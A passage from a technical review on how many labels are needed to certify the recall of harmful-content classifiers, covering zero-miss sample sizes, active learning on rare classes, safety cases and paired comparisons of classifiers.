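where $m$ is the average size of a family and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 299 harmful messages are then worth about 88 independent ones, which would support a recall of roughly 97%. Kaur treats the correction as an approximation, but similar examples always make a clean result weaker evidence than their number suggests.

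Kaur applies the zero-miss rule to tests of how often an AI model gives harmful answers. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 prompts with no harmful answers, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes 29,956. Seven of the eight public test suites in the paper have at least 299 prompts, and the largest has 2,100. Kaur concludes that these suites are big enough to test for common harms but far too small to test for rare ones.

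### What a small test can support

A team without enough harmful examples can still report an estimate, but the range around it will be wide. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) tested language models that scan transcripts of AI agents for signs of a faulty benchmark. In a set of 167 transcripts that people had checked, only ten contained a tool failure. One scanner caught nine of them, and its estimated recall after weighting was 74%, with a 95% confidence interval from 42% to 100%. The same scanner's interval was narrower for another fault with 62 examples, from 58% to 84%.

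A small sample can also be enough to guarantee a limit on errors, but the system then has to be more cautious. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) describes a program that analyzes videos of gallbladder surgery and confirms when the surgeon has a clear enough view to cut safely. Its certified rule limits how often it wrongly confirms a view, including in videos on which experts disagree. Only 135 of these disputed videos were available for setting the threshold. The rule confirmed 13% of the videos that did show a safe view. A threshold chosen with hindsight could have confirmed 24% while still meeting the limit for disputed videos. The paper attributes the difference to the safety margin needed with so few videos, the other limits the rule had to meet, and differences between the development and test data.

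For some rare events, there may not be enough cases to collect. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) estimates that it would take about 26,600 cases of ultrarare disease to certify that a diagnostic system is 80% accurate on the 10% of cases where it gives an answer. Cases of the same disease resemble each other, which raises the number further.

### Several kinds of harm

Developers may want a guarantee for each category of harm, because overall recall can hide a failure in one of them. Suppose they test eight categories separately, each with a 5% chance of a false pass. If the filter's recall is below 99% in all eight and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false pass is $1-0.95^8$, or about 34%.

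The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted chance of error by the number of tests. Each category gets $0.05/8 = 0.00625$, so it needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.00625}{\ln 0.99} \approx 504.98,$$

or 505 harmful examples without a miss. The chance of any false pass is then at most 5%, even if the tests are related. The requirement rises only from 299 to 505 because the number of tests enters through a logarithm.

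Most of the labels are needed for the rarest category. One random sample can serve all eight categories, but it has to be large enough to contain 505 examples of each. Threatening hate made up about 0.03% of OpenAI's random samples, and at that rate the sample would need about 1.7 million labels.

Developers need the correction if they plan to publish a separate guarantee for each category that passes. If they plan to release the filter only when all eight categories pass, 299 examples per category are enough. The filter would be released wrongly only if it passed in a category where its recall is below 99%, and the chance of that is already at most 5%.

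### The cost of estimating recall at random

Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, give a formula for estimating recall to a chosen precision, which is a slightly different task from showing that it exceeds some level. The number of random labels grows in proportion to

$$\frac{R(1-R)}{w^2\,b}.$$

- $R$ is the recall. $R(1-R)$ is the variance of the result for one harmful message, which the filter either catches or misses. It is largest at a recall of 50% and shrinks as recall approaches 100%.
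- $w$ is the precision, here the standard error of the estimate. It is squared because sampling error falls with the square root of the sample size, so halving the error takes four times as many labels.
- $b$ is the base rate. Only harmful messages carry information about recall, and $N$ random labels include about $Nb$ of them.

The filter in the million-message example has a recall of 95%. At a base rate of 0.1%, estimating this with a standard error of one percentage point takes

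$$\frac{0.95\times 0.05}{0.01^2\times 0.001} = 475{,}000$$

random labels, and the 95% confidence interval would still be about two points either side. The corresponding formula for accuracy has no base rate in it, because every message counts towards accuracy. It gives about 90 labels for the same standard error. This is another reason why published accuracy figures are so much easier to produce than trustworthy recall figures.

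The formula uses a normal approximation that becomes unreliable when the test contains very few misses. For a filter with perfect recall, the formula gives zero as the number of labels required. Developers who expect recall near 100% should use the zero-miss rule or an exact version that allows for misses.

### Finding a good classifier and knowing that it is good

Active learning theory has a version of this problem. Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman, in *The True Sample Complexity of Active Learning*, distinguish the number of labels a learner needs to reach an error below $\varepsilon$ from the number it needs to show that it has done so. To show this, the learner must output an upper bound on its own error along with the classifier, and with high probability the bound must be correct and below $\varepsilon$. The two numbers are often about the same when examples are chosen for labeling at random,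 but they can differ greatly in active learning.

Their main example is again a line, with the messages spread evenly along it and the harmful ones, if there are any, in a single stretch. The learner searches as before, with random labels and then binary search. If it runs out of labels before it finds a harmful message, it outputs a classifier that flags nothing. For a target error of 0.005%, the approximate numbers of labels are:

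| | Harmful stretch holding 0.1% of messages | No harmful messages |
|---|---|---|
| To reach the target error | 1,030 | 0 |
| To show that the error is below the target | 1,030 | 20,000 |

When there is a harmful stretch, the labels that locate it also prove that the classifier is good, because the learner knows there is only one stretch. When no messages are harmful, a classifier that flags nothing is perfect without any labels, but to prove this, people have to label messages in most of the 20,000 pieces of the line that each hold 0.005% of the messages.

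The labels collected so far can't show whether the learner has finished. Suppose people have labelled 5,000 random messages and found them all harmless. A classifier that flags nothing is perfect if no harmful messages exist. But if 0.01% of messages are harmful, that classifier misses all of them, and a random sample of 5,000 would still have a 61% chance of containing none.

A safety team usually has a harder problem than the learner in the left-hand column, because harm comes in more than one form. If there may be a second stretch, finding the first doesn't prove that the search is over. A filter might be excellent at detecting threats in standard English but miss all 40 threats in some dialect, which make up 0.004% of the messages.

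Balcan and colleagues fairly present their result as good news for active learning. They prove that as the target error shrinks, active learning eventually needs far fewer labels than random labelling to reach a good classifier, even on problems where earlier work had suggested it couldn't help. They assume perfect labels, unlimited unlabelled examples, and a set of classifiers that has limited complexity and includes one with no errors. The saving may also begin only after many labels. In the line example, the learner needs about $1/w$ labels to find a stretch that holds a share $w$ of the messages. For the 40 threats this is 25,000, so a team with a few thousand labels would probably see no benefit.

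The size of the gap is less clear when labels are noisy or no classifier is perfect. *Activized Learning* (2011) notes that all the published limits on the number of labels for that case also applied to learners that verify their own results, so it was still unknown whether learners could save labels by skipping the verification.

### Which labels count as evidence

Many companies already have large numbers of labels from moderators who review flagged messages. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that these labels alone can't establish an upper limit on the number of misses. Two pools could contain the same flagged messages even if every unflagged message is harmless in one and harmful in the other. A team that labels only flagged messages would get the same labels from both pools, so without further assumptions,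 any limit it sets on misses has to allow for the worse one.

The labels must also be new. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari require developers to finalize the classifier, or a short list of candidates, before they look at any test labels. If the classifier fails and the team uses the misses to improve it, those labels become training data, so the improved version needs a fresh test or a procedure for repeated testing that the team set up in advance. Even just learning that the classifier failed gives the team some information about the test set.

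Active learning is attractive partly because a team can retrain every few days with a few hundred labels. But if each new version needs its own guarantee, the team will need test labels every time it retrains, and testing could take almost all of the labelling budget.

As with guarantees for model labels, a limit on misses as a share of all items can be weak. In an example from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 1% of items are relevant, so limiting misses to 0.5% of all items guarantees a recall of only 50%.

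### What safety engineers ask for

Engineers who certify aircraft or medical devices usually treat a test result as one part of a safety case, which is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, set out a method called AMLAS for building such a case for a machine learning component. It has six stages:

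1. Describe the component's role, the system around it and the conditions in which it will operate.
2. Turn the system's safety requirements into measurable requirements for the model.
3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train candidate models and record the reasons for each design decision.
5. Verify the chosen model on data that played no part in its development.
6. Check that it still meets the requirements in the finished system, and monitor it in use.

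Their worked example is a stop-sign detector in a self-driving car. The engineers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. They then consider how many signs the car will pass, how many video frames it gets of each and how far away it must start braking. From this they derive a requirement that the detector recognise a sign in 95% of the frames where one is within 80 metres. Consecutive frames show the same sign in nearly the same light, so a test of this requirement would have to count signs as well as frames.

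The data should also cover every combination of conditions that can realistically occur. Paterson and colleagues list six conditions that affect the detector: rain, fog, the angle of glare, ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden, and damage to it. Each has three or four levels, which gives 1,728 combinations, and AMLAS doesn't set a number of examples for each one. To show 95% recall in every combination with the zero-miss rule, engineers would need 59 signs in each, or about 102,000 in total. For a self-harm filter, the conditions might include language, slang, the writer's age and how indirectly the message expresses intent, and nobody could list all the levels.

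Paterson and colleagues keep the verification data from the development team, who see how the model performs on it only after they consider the model fit for release. They want this data to contain more than its share of difficult but realistic cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog at dusk. Such cases are good for finding failures, but they can't replace a random sample, because recall on hard cases doesn't measure recall on real traffic. A safety team needs both kinds of test, and the zero-miss rule gives only the size of the random sample.

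In the safety case, the engineers then write down what they claim, where the claim applies, which assumptions it depends on and which test results support it. The detector in the worked example has to run on a smaller software library than the one used in development, and the smaller library stores the model's weights less precisely. Evidence about the original model doesn't automatically apply to the compressed one, so the engineers repeat the verification on the car's own hardware. A company that replaces a large safety classifier with a smaller, cheaper copy has the same problem.

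AMLAS has mostly been a framework for traditional supervised models, and Paterson and colleagues say it needs more work before it covers other kinds of machine learning. They also leave open how to choose precise safety measures and justify the data requirements. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, examine why safety arguments for autonomous AI systems remain uncertain. They propose combining several extensions to conventional methods, but say only that these may narrow the gap with ordinary safety-critical systems. A well-organised safety case makes its assumptions easier to challenge, but it can't supply missing test data.

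### The reply that random labelling is the dearest way to test

The requirement of 299 harmful examples is modest, but nearly all of the 299,000 labels go to harmless messages that people read while looking for those examples. Critics of this view therefore say developers should search for harmful messages more efficiently. Marchant and Rubinstein derived their formula to show how impractical random sampling becomes when one class is rare. They recommend sampling informative examples more often for labelling and correcting for this with importance weighting, which is one of several sampling designs that need fewer labels.

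Developers could also collect harmful examples by searching for them. Attenberg and Provost bought pages of a rare class for about twice the price of a label, so at that rate 299 examples would cost as much as about 600 labels. The guarantee would then apply to the kinds of harmful messages that searchers find. If the searchers and the people who built the training set think of the same kinds of harm, the filter could catch all 299 and still miss every threat in the dialect.

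Kaur argues for using skilled attackers on different grounds. Suppose a red-team campaign, an organised attempt to make a model produce harmful output, would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Getting equally strong evidence from a fixed set of prompts could take about 4,400 prompts, if the harm rate were 0.1% for the unsafe model and 0.05% for the safe one. The campaign success rates are invented for illustration, and a team would have to measure them on models known to be safe or unsafe. A failed campaign is weak evidence about recall on ordinary messages, but it is useful evidence about deliberate attacks, which may be very rare in a random sample of traffic.

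Any sampling design can save only so many labels if the guarantee has to hold wherever the misses are. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove this by imagining $m$ harmful messages hidden at random among $N_0$ unflagged ones. If people label $T$ of the unflagged messages, their chance of finding any of the hidden ones is at most $mT/N_0$. If they find none, their labels are the same as they would be for a filter with no misses, so they approve the filter. To keep false approvals rare, $T$ has to be on the order of $N_0/m$. This holds even if people choose each message after seeing all the earlier labels.

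Suppose a filter leaves 990,000 messages in the million-message pool unflagged and misses none of the 1,000 harmful ones. To show a recall of at least 99%, the team has to rule out 11 or more misses. A simple random audit of the unflagged messages takes about 236,000 labels to do this. If the team wants at most a 5% chance each of approving a bad filter and of rejecting a perfect one, no method can average fewer than 81,000 labels. A better design can therefore save at most about two-thirds of the labels, unless the team assumes something about where the misses are. The most natural assumption is that misses score close to the threshold, but that is false for confident misses.

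## Whether classifiers trained on fewer labels miss more rare cases

A team that can't get a guarantee can still check whether a classifier trained on a few hundred chosen labels misses more harm than one trained on many thousands, which is easier. Few published studies make this comparison. Most compare chosen labels with the same number of random ones, which tests the selection rule but not what a team loses by labelling less. Most also report an average over all classes, which can stay almost the same even when results for a rare class get much worse.

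### Fair baselines

Some early successes of active learning came from comparisons between poorly trained classifiers. In *Parting with Illusions about Deep Active Learning*, Mittal, Tatarchenko and colleagues (2019) tested several ways of choosing which images to label on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 equally common classes. They first trained without augmentation, the usual practice of adding altered copies of each image. Every method beat random selection on CIFAR-10, the best by 3.2 percentage points. With modern augmentation, all the scores rose a lot and the active learning methods scored within 0.4 points of each other.

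Semi-supervised learning, which also trains on the unlabelled images, helped much more than selection. With labels for 5,000 randomly chosen images, it almost matched active learning alone with 20,000 labels. When Mittal and colleagues started with only 250 labels on CIFAR-10 or 500 on CIFAR-100, no selection method consistently beat random selection, and some did considerably worse. They guessed that selection had skewed the mix of training examples, and that this hurt more than the informative examples helped.

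Lüth, Bungert and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation*, listed five weaknesses in how researchers had tested active learning:

1. They used too few kinds of data, usually with equally common classes.
2. They tried only one size of starting set.
3. They tried only one batch size, or only large ones.
4. They didn't tune the classifier properly.
5. They ignored other ways of saving labels, such as pretraining on unlabelled data.

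Through better tuning alone, Lüth and colleagues trained a network on 200 labelled images that matched the accuracy an earlier study had needed 1,000 to reach. But the tuning also used labels, in a validation set five times the size of the starting set.

Active learning still helped after Lüth and colleagues had corrected all five. Its lead over random selection was generally larger on data with rare classes, where it appeared even with small starting sets. Kirk and colleagues saw the same pattern in abusive text. But on traffic-camera images that Lüth and colleagues had kept out of development, some selection rules did worse than random selection, which could not have been predicted from the development data. BADGE, a rule that picks examples that differ from each other and that the classifier is uncertain about, never did worse than random selection.

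A team can't try several rules on its own pool and keep the best, because each rule would need its own set of labels. So it has to choose one based on results from other people's data.

A team will overestimate how much its labels improve a safety classifier if its baseline leaves out easy methods that need no new labels. Markov and colleagues trained a moderation model on public data, then added 100,000 unlabelled messages from OpenAI's traffic. Their method pushes the model towards features common to both sources. Without any new labels, the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.063 to 0.281 for self-harm and from 0.393 to 0.643 for threatening hate. Once the training set also included 60,000 labelled messages from real traffic, the same method raised the self-harm score only from 0.621 to 0.632.

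### How selection skews the classes

Two years later, *Active Learning at the ImageNet Scale* (Emam, Chu and colleagues, 2021) supported Mittal and colleagues' guess about distortion, using 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. In one experiment, the researchers kept a pretrained network fixed and trained only its last layer, which is similar to training a probe on a chatbot's activations. Only one existing selection method beat random selection, and most did worse.

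The methods had concentrated on some classes and neglected others. After a single round, the worst one, which picks the images on which the model is least confident, had labelled about 12 times as many images of its most-sampled class as of its least-sampled one. Emam and colleagues built a selector that used the true classes, which a real selector would not know, to draw the same number of random images from each. It beat ordinary random selection by about six points. The advantage disappeared when they retrained the whole network, so the skew probably matters most for small classifiers trained on fixed features.

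The paper's own method, BASE, selects an equal number of images from near each class's boundary. With a newer pretrained network, training on 71% of the labels, chosen by BASE, matched the 81.2% accuracy of training on all of them. Training on a random 71% gave 80.7% accuracy.

In *Class-Balanced Active Learning for Image Classification*, Zolfaghari Bengar, van de Weijer and colleagues (2021) removed 70% or 90% of the images from half of the classes in CIFAR-10. The selection methods mostly reproduced this imbalance, and it grew from round to round. In Kirk and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, uncertainty sampling moved the training set towards an even split of abusive and non-abusive examples. The number of classes may explain the difference. With two classes, an uncertain example lies between the rare class and the common one, but with ten it may lie between two common classes, and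 labelling it then does little to help the classifier recognise the rare ones. A moderation system that scores each category of harm separately is closer to the two-class case.

To correct the skew, Zolfaghari Bengar and colleagues choose the batch that minimises

$$-\sum_i z_i H_i + \lambda\,\lVert \Omega - P^{\mathsf T} z\rVert_1,$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if example $i$ is in the batch and 0 otherwise, $H_i$ is the entropy of the model's prediction, $\Omega$ lists how many more examples each class needs for balance, and $P$ holds the predicted class probabilities. The first term favours uncertain examples and the second penalises an unbalanced batch, with $\lambda$ setting the trade-off. Accuracy rose by about a point or less on most versions of CIFAR-10 and by up to 3.3 points on CIFAR-100.

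The balancing method has to use predicted classes because the true ones are unknown. If the classifier confidently predicts that a harmful example is harmless, the method treats it as harmless and does nothing to find the mistake. Inaccurate probabilities cause a related problem. *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025) attributes biased selection to uncertainty scores that don't match how often the model is wrong. It tested an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10, and its method, which corrects the scores, was more accurate than other uncertainty-based rules.

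Selection that favours a rare class doesn't always favour the dangerous one. In *Deep Active Learning for Lung Disease Severity Classification from Chest X-rays* (2025), healthy lungs were the minority. Entropy sampling raised their share of the labelled images from 13.3% to 35.3% and cut the error rate from 11% to 6%. When the task had three classes, another method of selecting images by uncertainty reduced the share of severe cases among the labelled images from 49.3% to 27.8%. The overall error rate also fell, but a hospital would also want to know how many severe cases the model missed.

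### Methods built for rare classes

Nuggehalli, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Algorithm for Deep Active Learning under Imbalance via Optimal Separation*, trace part of the problem to the score of 0.5. When one class is rare, the examples that score near 0.5 may nearly all belong to the common class. Their method, DIRECT, looks for a better place to label:

1. It ranks the unlabelled examples by score.
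2. It spends half of the round's labels finding the cut-off that separates the classes with the fewest errors. It does this by sampling at random within an interval and then narrowing the interval.
3. It spends the other half on the examples closest to that cut-off.

Nuggehalli and colleagues report that DIRECT needed over 60% fewer labels than the best existing method, and over 80% fewer than random selection, to reach the same balanced accuracy. It was also less affected by labelling mistakes. When they changed 20% of the labels at random in one experiment, the existing methods did worse than random selection, while DIRECT still saved more than 60% of the labels.

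The DIRECT paper also breaks down its results by how common each class was in an unbalanced version of ImageNet. DIRECT did much better than the competing methods on the rarer classes and slightly worse on the most common ones. This is direct evidence that carefully selecting which examples to label can help rare classes in particular.

Two other methods, which look for examples resembling known rare ones, collected more rare examples than DIRECT did but produced significantly worse classifiers. Finding more harmful examples, as OpenAI did with a 22-fold increase for threatening hate, is therefore weak evidence about recall.

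DIRECT's search also won't reach a kind of threat that scores below every known harmful message, because the search interval ends near the lowest-scoring rare example that people have already labelled.

Giving rare classes more weight helps in other methods too. Zhang and colleagues combined a small classifier with a foundation model, then tested the method without class weights on a text task with noisy labels. With 6% of the pool labelled, removing the weights lowered balanced accuracy from 51.0% to 47.8% on the pool and by about 12% on new data.

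*Algorithm Selection for Deep Active Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2023) presents TAILOR, a program that chooses among rules for selecting examples to label, without a separate trial of each rule. TAILOR divides each batch among several rules and rewards each rule for the labels it brings in. An example from a class with $n$ labels so far earns a reward proportional to $1/n$, so rules that find classes with few labels get more of the next batch. TAILOR did about as well as the best single rule, or better, on nine of ten datasets. The reward depends only on classes that appear among the labels, so a kind of harm that no rule finds has no effect on the choice.

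### What the scores measure

*Active Learning for Planet Habitability Classification under Extreme Class Imbalance* (2026) reports that, early in training, a form of uncertainty sampling had an average recall of 92.5% for potentially habitable planets over 20 runs, compared with 45.9% for random selection. Random selection still had much lower recall at the end of the labelling budget. The result is encouraging, but planets described by physical measurements are probably easier to classify than messages.

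The other studies mostly report averages:

| Study | Main score | Results for rare classes |
|---|---|---|
| Mittal and colleagues | Accuracy on equally common classes | No rare classes in the image classification tests |
| Emam and colleagues | Accuracy | Not separate |
| Zolfaghari Bengar and colleagues | Accuracy on a balanced test set | Not separate |
| Lüth and colleagues | Accuracy or balanced accuracy | Not separate |
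| Nuggehalli and colleagues | Balanced accuracy | By class frequency on one dataset |
| Zhang and colleagues | Balanced accuracy | By class on one dataset |
| *Active Learning for Planet Habitability Classification under Extreme Class Imbalance* | Recall, precision, F1 and balanced accuracy | Recall on the rare class |

A drop in recall for one class is easier to see in balanced accuracy when there are fewer classes. With 1,000 classes, a classifier that stops recognising one of them entirely loses at most 0.1 points. With two, a one-point drop in recall for one class lowers the score by half a point, which is much easier to notice. But a two-class score still gives equal weight to a one-point rise in the miss rate and a one-point rise in the false-alarm rate. In the million-message pool, a filter with 94% recall and no false alarms has a balanced accuracy of 97%, the same as a filter that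 catches every harmful message but wrongly flags 59,940 harmless ones.

OpenAI's evidence comes from the right kind of data, but its validation set may contain too few rare cases to measure performance on them reliably. Markov and colleagues don't say whether they drew the set's roughly 5,500 samples at random. If they did, it would contain only about two cases of threatening hate, so measured recall could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The area under the precision-recall curve would also be unstable. A classifier that ranked the two cases first and second would score 1.0, but two harmless messages between them would lower the score to 0.75.

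If the set contained extra harmful messages, the scores would vary less, but precision would look better than it is on real traffic. If an earlier classifier helped pick those messages, the set would contain few harmful messages that the classifier had confidently labeled harmless. Either way, the experiment is good evidence that active selection improved the model overall, but weak evidence about recall on the rarest harms.

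The comparisons suggest that, for the same number of labels, classifiers trained on well-chosen examples usually miss fewer rare cases than those trained on random ones. They provide much less evidence on whether 400 chosen labels can replace 100,000. Kirk and colleagues compared a few hundred labels with 20,000, but used a score that averages over abusive and harmless text. Google's comparison on ads measured agreement with experts rather than misses.

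### What practitioners report

People who use active learning have similar doubts. Between December 2024 and January 2025, Romberg, Schröder and colleagues surveyed 144 researchers and practitioners who work with language data (*Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, 2025). They found three obstacles that a similar survey had identified in 2009: complicated set-up, poor tools, and uncertainty about whether the method will cut costs. The saving depends on the data, the model and the selection rule, so a team can't reliably estimate it before starting.

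The survey covers 33 recent projects in which people did the labelling. Respondents considered 91% of the projects successful, but only 67% of respondents said active learning had been effective. Sampling bias made active learning less effective in 15% of the projects, and in 9% active learning did not reduce the effort. Still, 28 of the 33 respondents would use it again. The sample probably favours active learning, since Romberg and colleagues emailed 601 people who had published on it.

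Only 30% of the projects decided when to stop labelling by testing the model on separate labelled data, while 39% stopped when the budget ran out. A team that stops for lack of money may have no labels left to check what its classifier misses.

### Comparing two classifiers where they disagree

A team can measure the cost of its own saving if it has both classifiers, the cheap one and one trained on many more labels. The second might be the filter already in use. It runs both on the same pool and sorts the harmful messages into four groups: $a$ that both flag, $b$ that only the costly classifier flags, $c$ that only the cheap one flags, and $d$ that neither flags. If $H$ is the total number of harmful messages, the difference in recall is

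$$\frac{a+b}{H}-\frac{a+c}{H}=\frac{b-c}{H}.$$

To compare how many harmful messages two classifiers miss, people need to label only the messages that one flags and the other doesn't. Harmful messages that both catch or both miss don't affect the difference between the two counts.

Suppose one classifier is trained on many labels and another on fewer. Each flags 10,000 of a million messages, and 8,000 of those are flagged by both. That leaves 2,000 messages that only one classifier flags and 2,000 that only the other does, so people label those 4,000. They find 60 harmful messages that only the classifier with more labels caught and 35 that only the one with fewer labels caught, a difference of 25. If the million messages include 1,000 harmful ones, the recall of the classifier with fewer labels is 2.5 percentage points lower. Labelling the other 996,000 messages would not change the difference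 of 25, because the two classifiers agree on all of them.

*Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) uses similar logic to pick the best of many language models for a task. People give the correct answers to the questions on which the leading models' answers differ most. In tests on 23 datasets, this method needed up to 81.8% fewer annotations than the strongest rival method to find the best model. "Best" meant the highest average score, so the result supports labelling cases where models disagree but doesn't show that the chosen model is good on rare cases.

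The team won't know $H$, but it can still bound how much recall is lost. $H$ is at least $a+b+c$, and the team can estimate $a$ by labeling a small random sample of the 8,000 messages that both classifiers flagged. If 89 of 800 sampled messages are harmful, $a$ is about 890, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 725 to 1,055. Even at the low end of that interval, $H$ is at least $725+60+35=820$, so the classifier trained on fewer labels loses at most 25 in 820, or about three points of recall.

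Four precautions keep the comparison fair:

- Both classifiers should flag about the same number of messages, because a classifier can raise its recall just by flagging more.
- The pool should contain no messages from either training set.
- The people who label the disagreements shouldn't know which classifier flagged which message.
- A second person should check every message labelled harmful. If labellers wrongly call 1% of the 3,905 harmless disagreements harmful, they add about 39 false cases to the 95 real ones.

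### Chance and the acceptable loss

For this pool, the difference of 25 is a fact. The team also wants to know whether the cheap classifier would do worse on other messages from the same source, and there chance matters. McNemar's test asks how surprising a split of 60 to 35 would be if each harmful disagreement were equally likely to go either way. The test statistic is

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{25^2}{95}\approx 6.6,$$

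which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01. A split this uneven would occur about once in 100 times by chance, so the cheap classifier probably does miss more.

A result that isn't significant is harder to interpret, because a small test can miss a real difference. If the team had labelled only 800 of the disagreements, it might have found a split of 12 to 7, with a p-value of about 0.25, even though the true gap between the classifiers would be unchanged. A team that wants to save money could therefore pass almost any classifier by running a small enough test.

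A non-inferiority test avoids this by making the team show that the loss is small. Before labelling anything, the team fixes a margin, which is the largest loss of recall it will accept. It adopts the cheap classifier only if the upper confidence limit on the loss is below the margin. With 95% confidence, the limit is approximately

$$\frac{b-c}{H}+1.645\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/H}}{H},$$

which in the example is 2.5 points plus 1.6, or 4.1 points. The cheap classifier passes with a margin of five points and fails with a margin of three. (It can pass at five points and still be significantly worse, because the test only asks whether the loss is tolerable.) If the team chose the margin after seeing the 4.1, it could always choose one that the classifier passes.

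Small margins need many more labels. The table assumes that the two classifiers are in fact equally good, that they disagree as often as in the example, and that the team wants an 80% chance of passing:

| Margin | Harmful messages in the pool | Disagreements to label |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 235 | 940 |
| 2 points | 1,470 | 5,900 |
| 1 point | 5,870 | 23,500 |

At a base rate of 0.1%, the last row requires a pool of nearly six million messages, but people read only 23,500 of them. That is more than most teams label for training under active learning, though a large platform could still label that many for ordinary categories of abuse.

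The result applies only to these two classifiers, not to the two training methods in general. A classifier trained on fewer labels might miss different messages if it started from different seed examples, so a team that plans to retrain often should repeat the comparison over several training runs.

### Each category separately

The team should repeat the comparison for each category of harm. Suppose the 95 harmful disagreements in the example divide up like this:

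| Category | Harmful messages in the pool | Caught only by the costly classifier | Caught only by the cheap classifier | Loss of recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 600 | 22 | 24 | −0.3 points |
| Self-harm | 360 | 14 | 11 | 0.8 points |
| Threats in some dialect | 40 | 24 | 0 | 60 points |
| All | 1,000 | 60 | 35 | 2.5 points |

The classifier trained on fewer labels is about as good as the one trained on more labels at detecting harassment and self-harm, but it misses more than half of the threats. It would still have passed the overall test at a margin of five points. To detect this weakness, the team only has to record the category of each disagreement when labeling it.

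With small counts, the team should use the exact version of McNemar's test, which treats each harmful disagreement as a fair coin toss. A split of five to zero has a p-value of 0.06 and a split of six to zero has 0.03, so a category with fewer than six harmful disagreements can't give a significant result at the 5% level. With eight categories and a Bonferroni correction, the smallest significant split is nine to zero.

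Showing that a rare category is safe takes more data than showing that it has a problem. Even if, among the 40 threats, the classifier trained on more labels had caught none that the other missed, the true loss could still be as high as seven points, by the zero-miss rule. Forty threats are therefore too few to show that the loss is within a one-point margin. The team can run both classifiers on more months of traffic, which requires no new labels. If the classifiers score threats separately, people need to label only the messages on which the two threat scores lead to different decisions.

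### Harms that both classifiers miss

The cancellation that reduces the labeling needed for this comparison also removes the harmful messages that neither classifier flags. The more of these there are, the smaller the loss in recall appears. In the example, $a$ is 890 and the pool contains 1,000 harmful messages, so both classifiers miss 15. Suppose they both miss 1,015 instead. The pool then contains 2,000 harmful messages, and recall is 47.5% for the classifier trained on more labels and about 46% for the one trained on fewer. People would label the same 4,000 messages and find the same 60 and 35, but the loss would be only 1.25 points instead of 2.5.

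Two classifiers will probably miss some of the same harmful messages, especially if they share a pretrained model or seed examples from the same keyword search. A third classifier with a different design would flag some of these messages and so disagree with the first two. People can find the harmful messages that all three miss only by labeling messages that no classifier flagged.

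## Whether missed cases can be counted with few labels

Labelling unflagged messages at random is a slow way to count the harmful messages that a classifier misses. In the million-message pool, 50 of the 990,000 unflagged messages are harmful, so people find about one for every 20,000 they label. Several research groups have tried to do better by choosing test examples as carefully as active learning chooses training examples.

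### Why training labels make a poor test set

The few thousand examples that people label during active learning can give the wrong recall if a team also tests the classifier on them. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and people have labelled every message that scored between 0.1 and 0.9. The classifier catches 950 of 1,000 harmful messages, so its true recall is 95%, and 350 of the messages it catches are in the labelled band. If 40 of its 50 misses are also in the band, the team would measure a recall of 350 out of 390, or 90%. If only 10 of the misses are in the band, the team would measure 350 out of 360, or 97%. The team can't tell from these labels which case it is in.

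Testing on training data adds a separate bias, which would remain even if people had labelled the whole band and everything outside it.

Test sets built by rule of thumb can mislead in the same way. Mussmann, Jia and Liang (2020), in *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks*, studied models that decide whether two questions on the website Quora mean the same thing. On the usual test set, where the non-matching pairs are mostly near-misses that somebody picked out, the best model had an F1 of 80%. They also tested the models on all possible pairs of questions, of which about one in 190,000 is a true match. Even at a threshold that caught only 20% of the matches, at most 3.5% of the pairs a model labeled as matches were true matches. The models made surprising mistakes on pairs of unrelated questions, and the usual test set had very few of those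 pairs.

### Weights that correct for uneven selection

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, show how to remove the bias that comes from selection. They use importance weighting, adapted to a pool that shrinks as people label it. The program has to pick examples at random, with unequal but known chances. The estimated error is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m L_m, \qquad v_m = 1+(r_m-1)\,\frac{N-M}{N-m},$$

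where $N$ is the size of the pool, $M$ is the number of labels, and $L_m$ is the classifier's error on the $m$-th labelled example. The ratio $r_m$ is the chance that this example would have had at that step under purely random sampling, divided by the chance it actually had. If all the remaining examples are equally likely, $r_m$ is 1 and so is every weight. In a large pool with few labels, the weight is close to $r_m$.

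This gives the right answer on average if every example has some chance of being selected. Uncertainty sampling breaks that condition because it always takes the examples with scores closest to 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues show that the estimate then leaves out errors in the part of the pool that is never selected. If 40 of the 50 misses are there, the team will estimate 10 misses and a recall of 99%, however many labels it collects.

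Their remedy is for the program to ignore the selection rule with some small probability and pick from the whole pool at random. But a single audit can still be far off. If each of the 40 low-scoring misses has a 0.1% chance of selection, 96% of audits will find none of them and overestimate recall, and most of the others will give an estimate near 50%.

The weights are less useful in training. Farquhar and colleagues found that they improved simple models such as linear regression but could make neural networks worse, because the bias of active learning sometimes helps a network to generalise. A team can therefore train without the weights and still need them for testing. It also needs new labels for the test, since the weights do not correct the bias from testing on training data.

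### Sampling each band of scores separately

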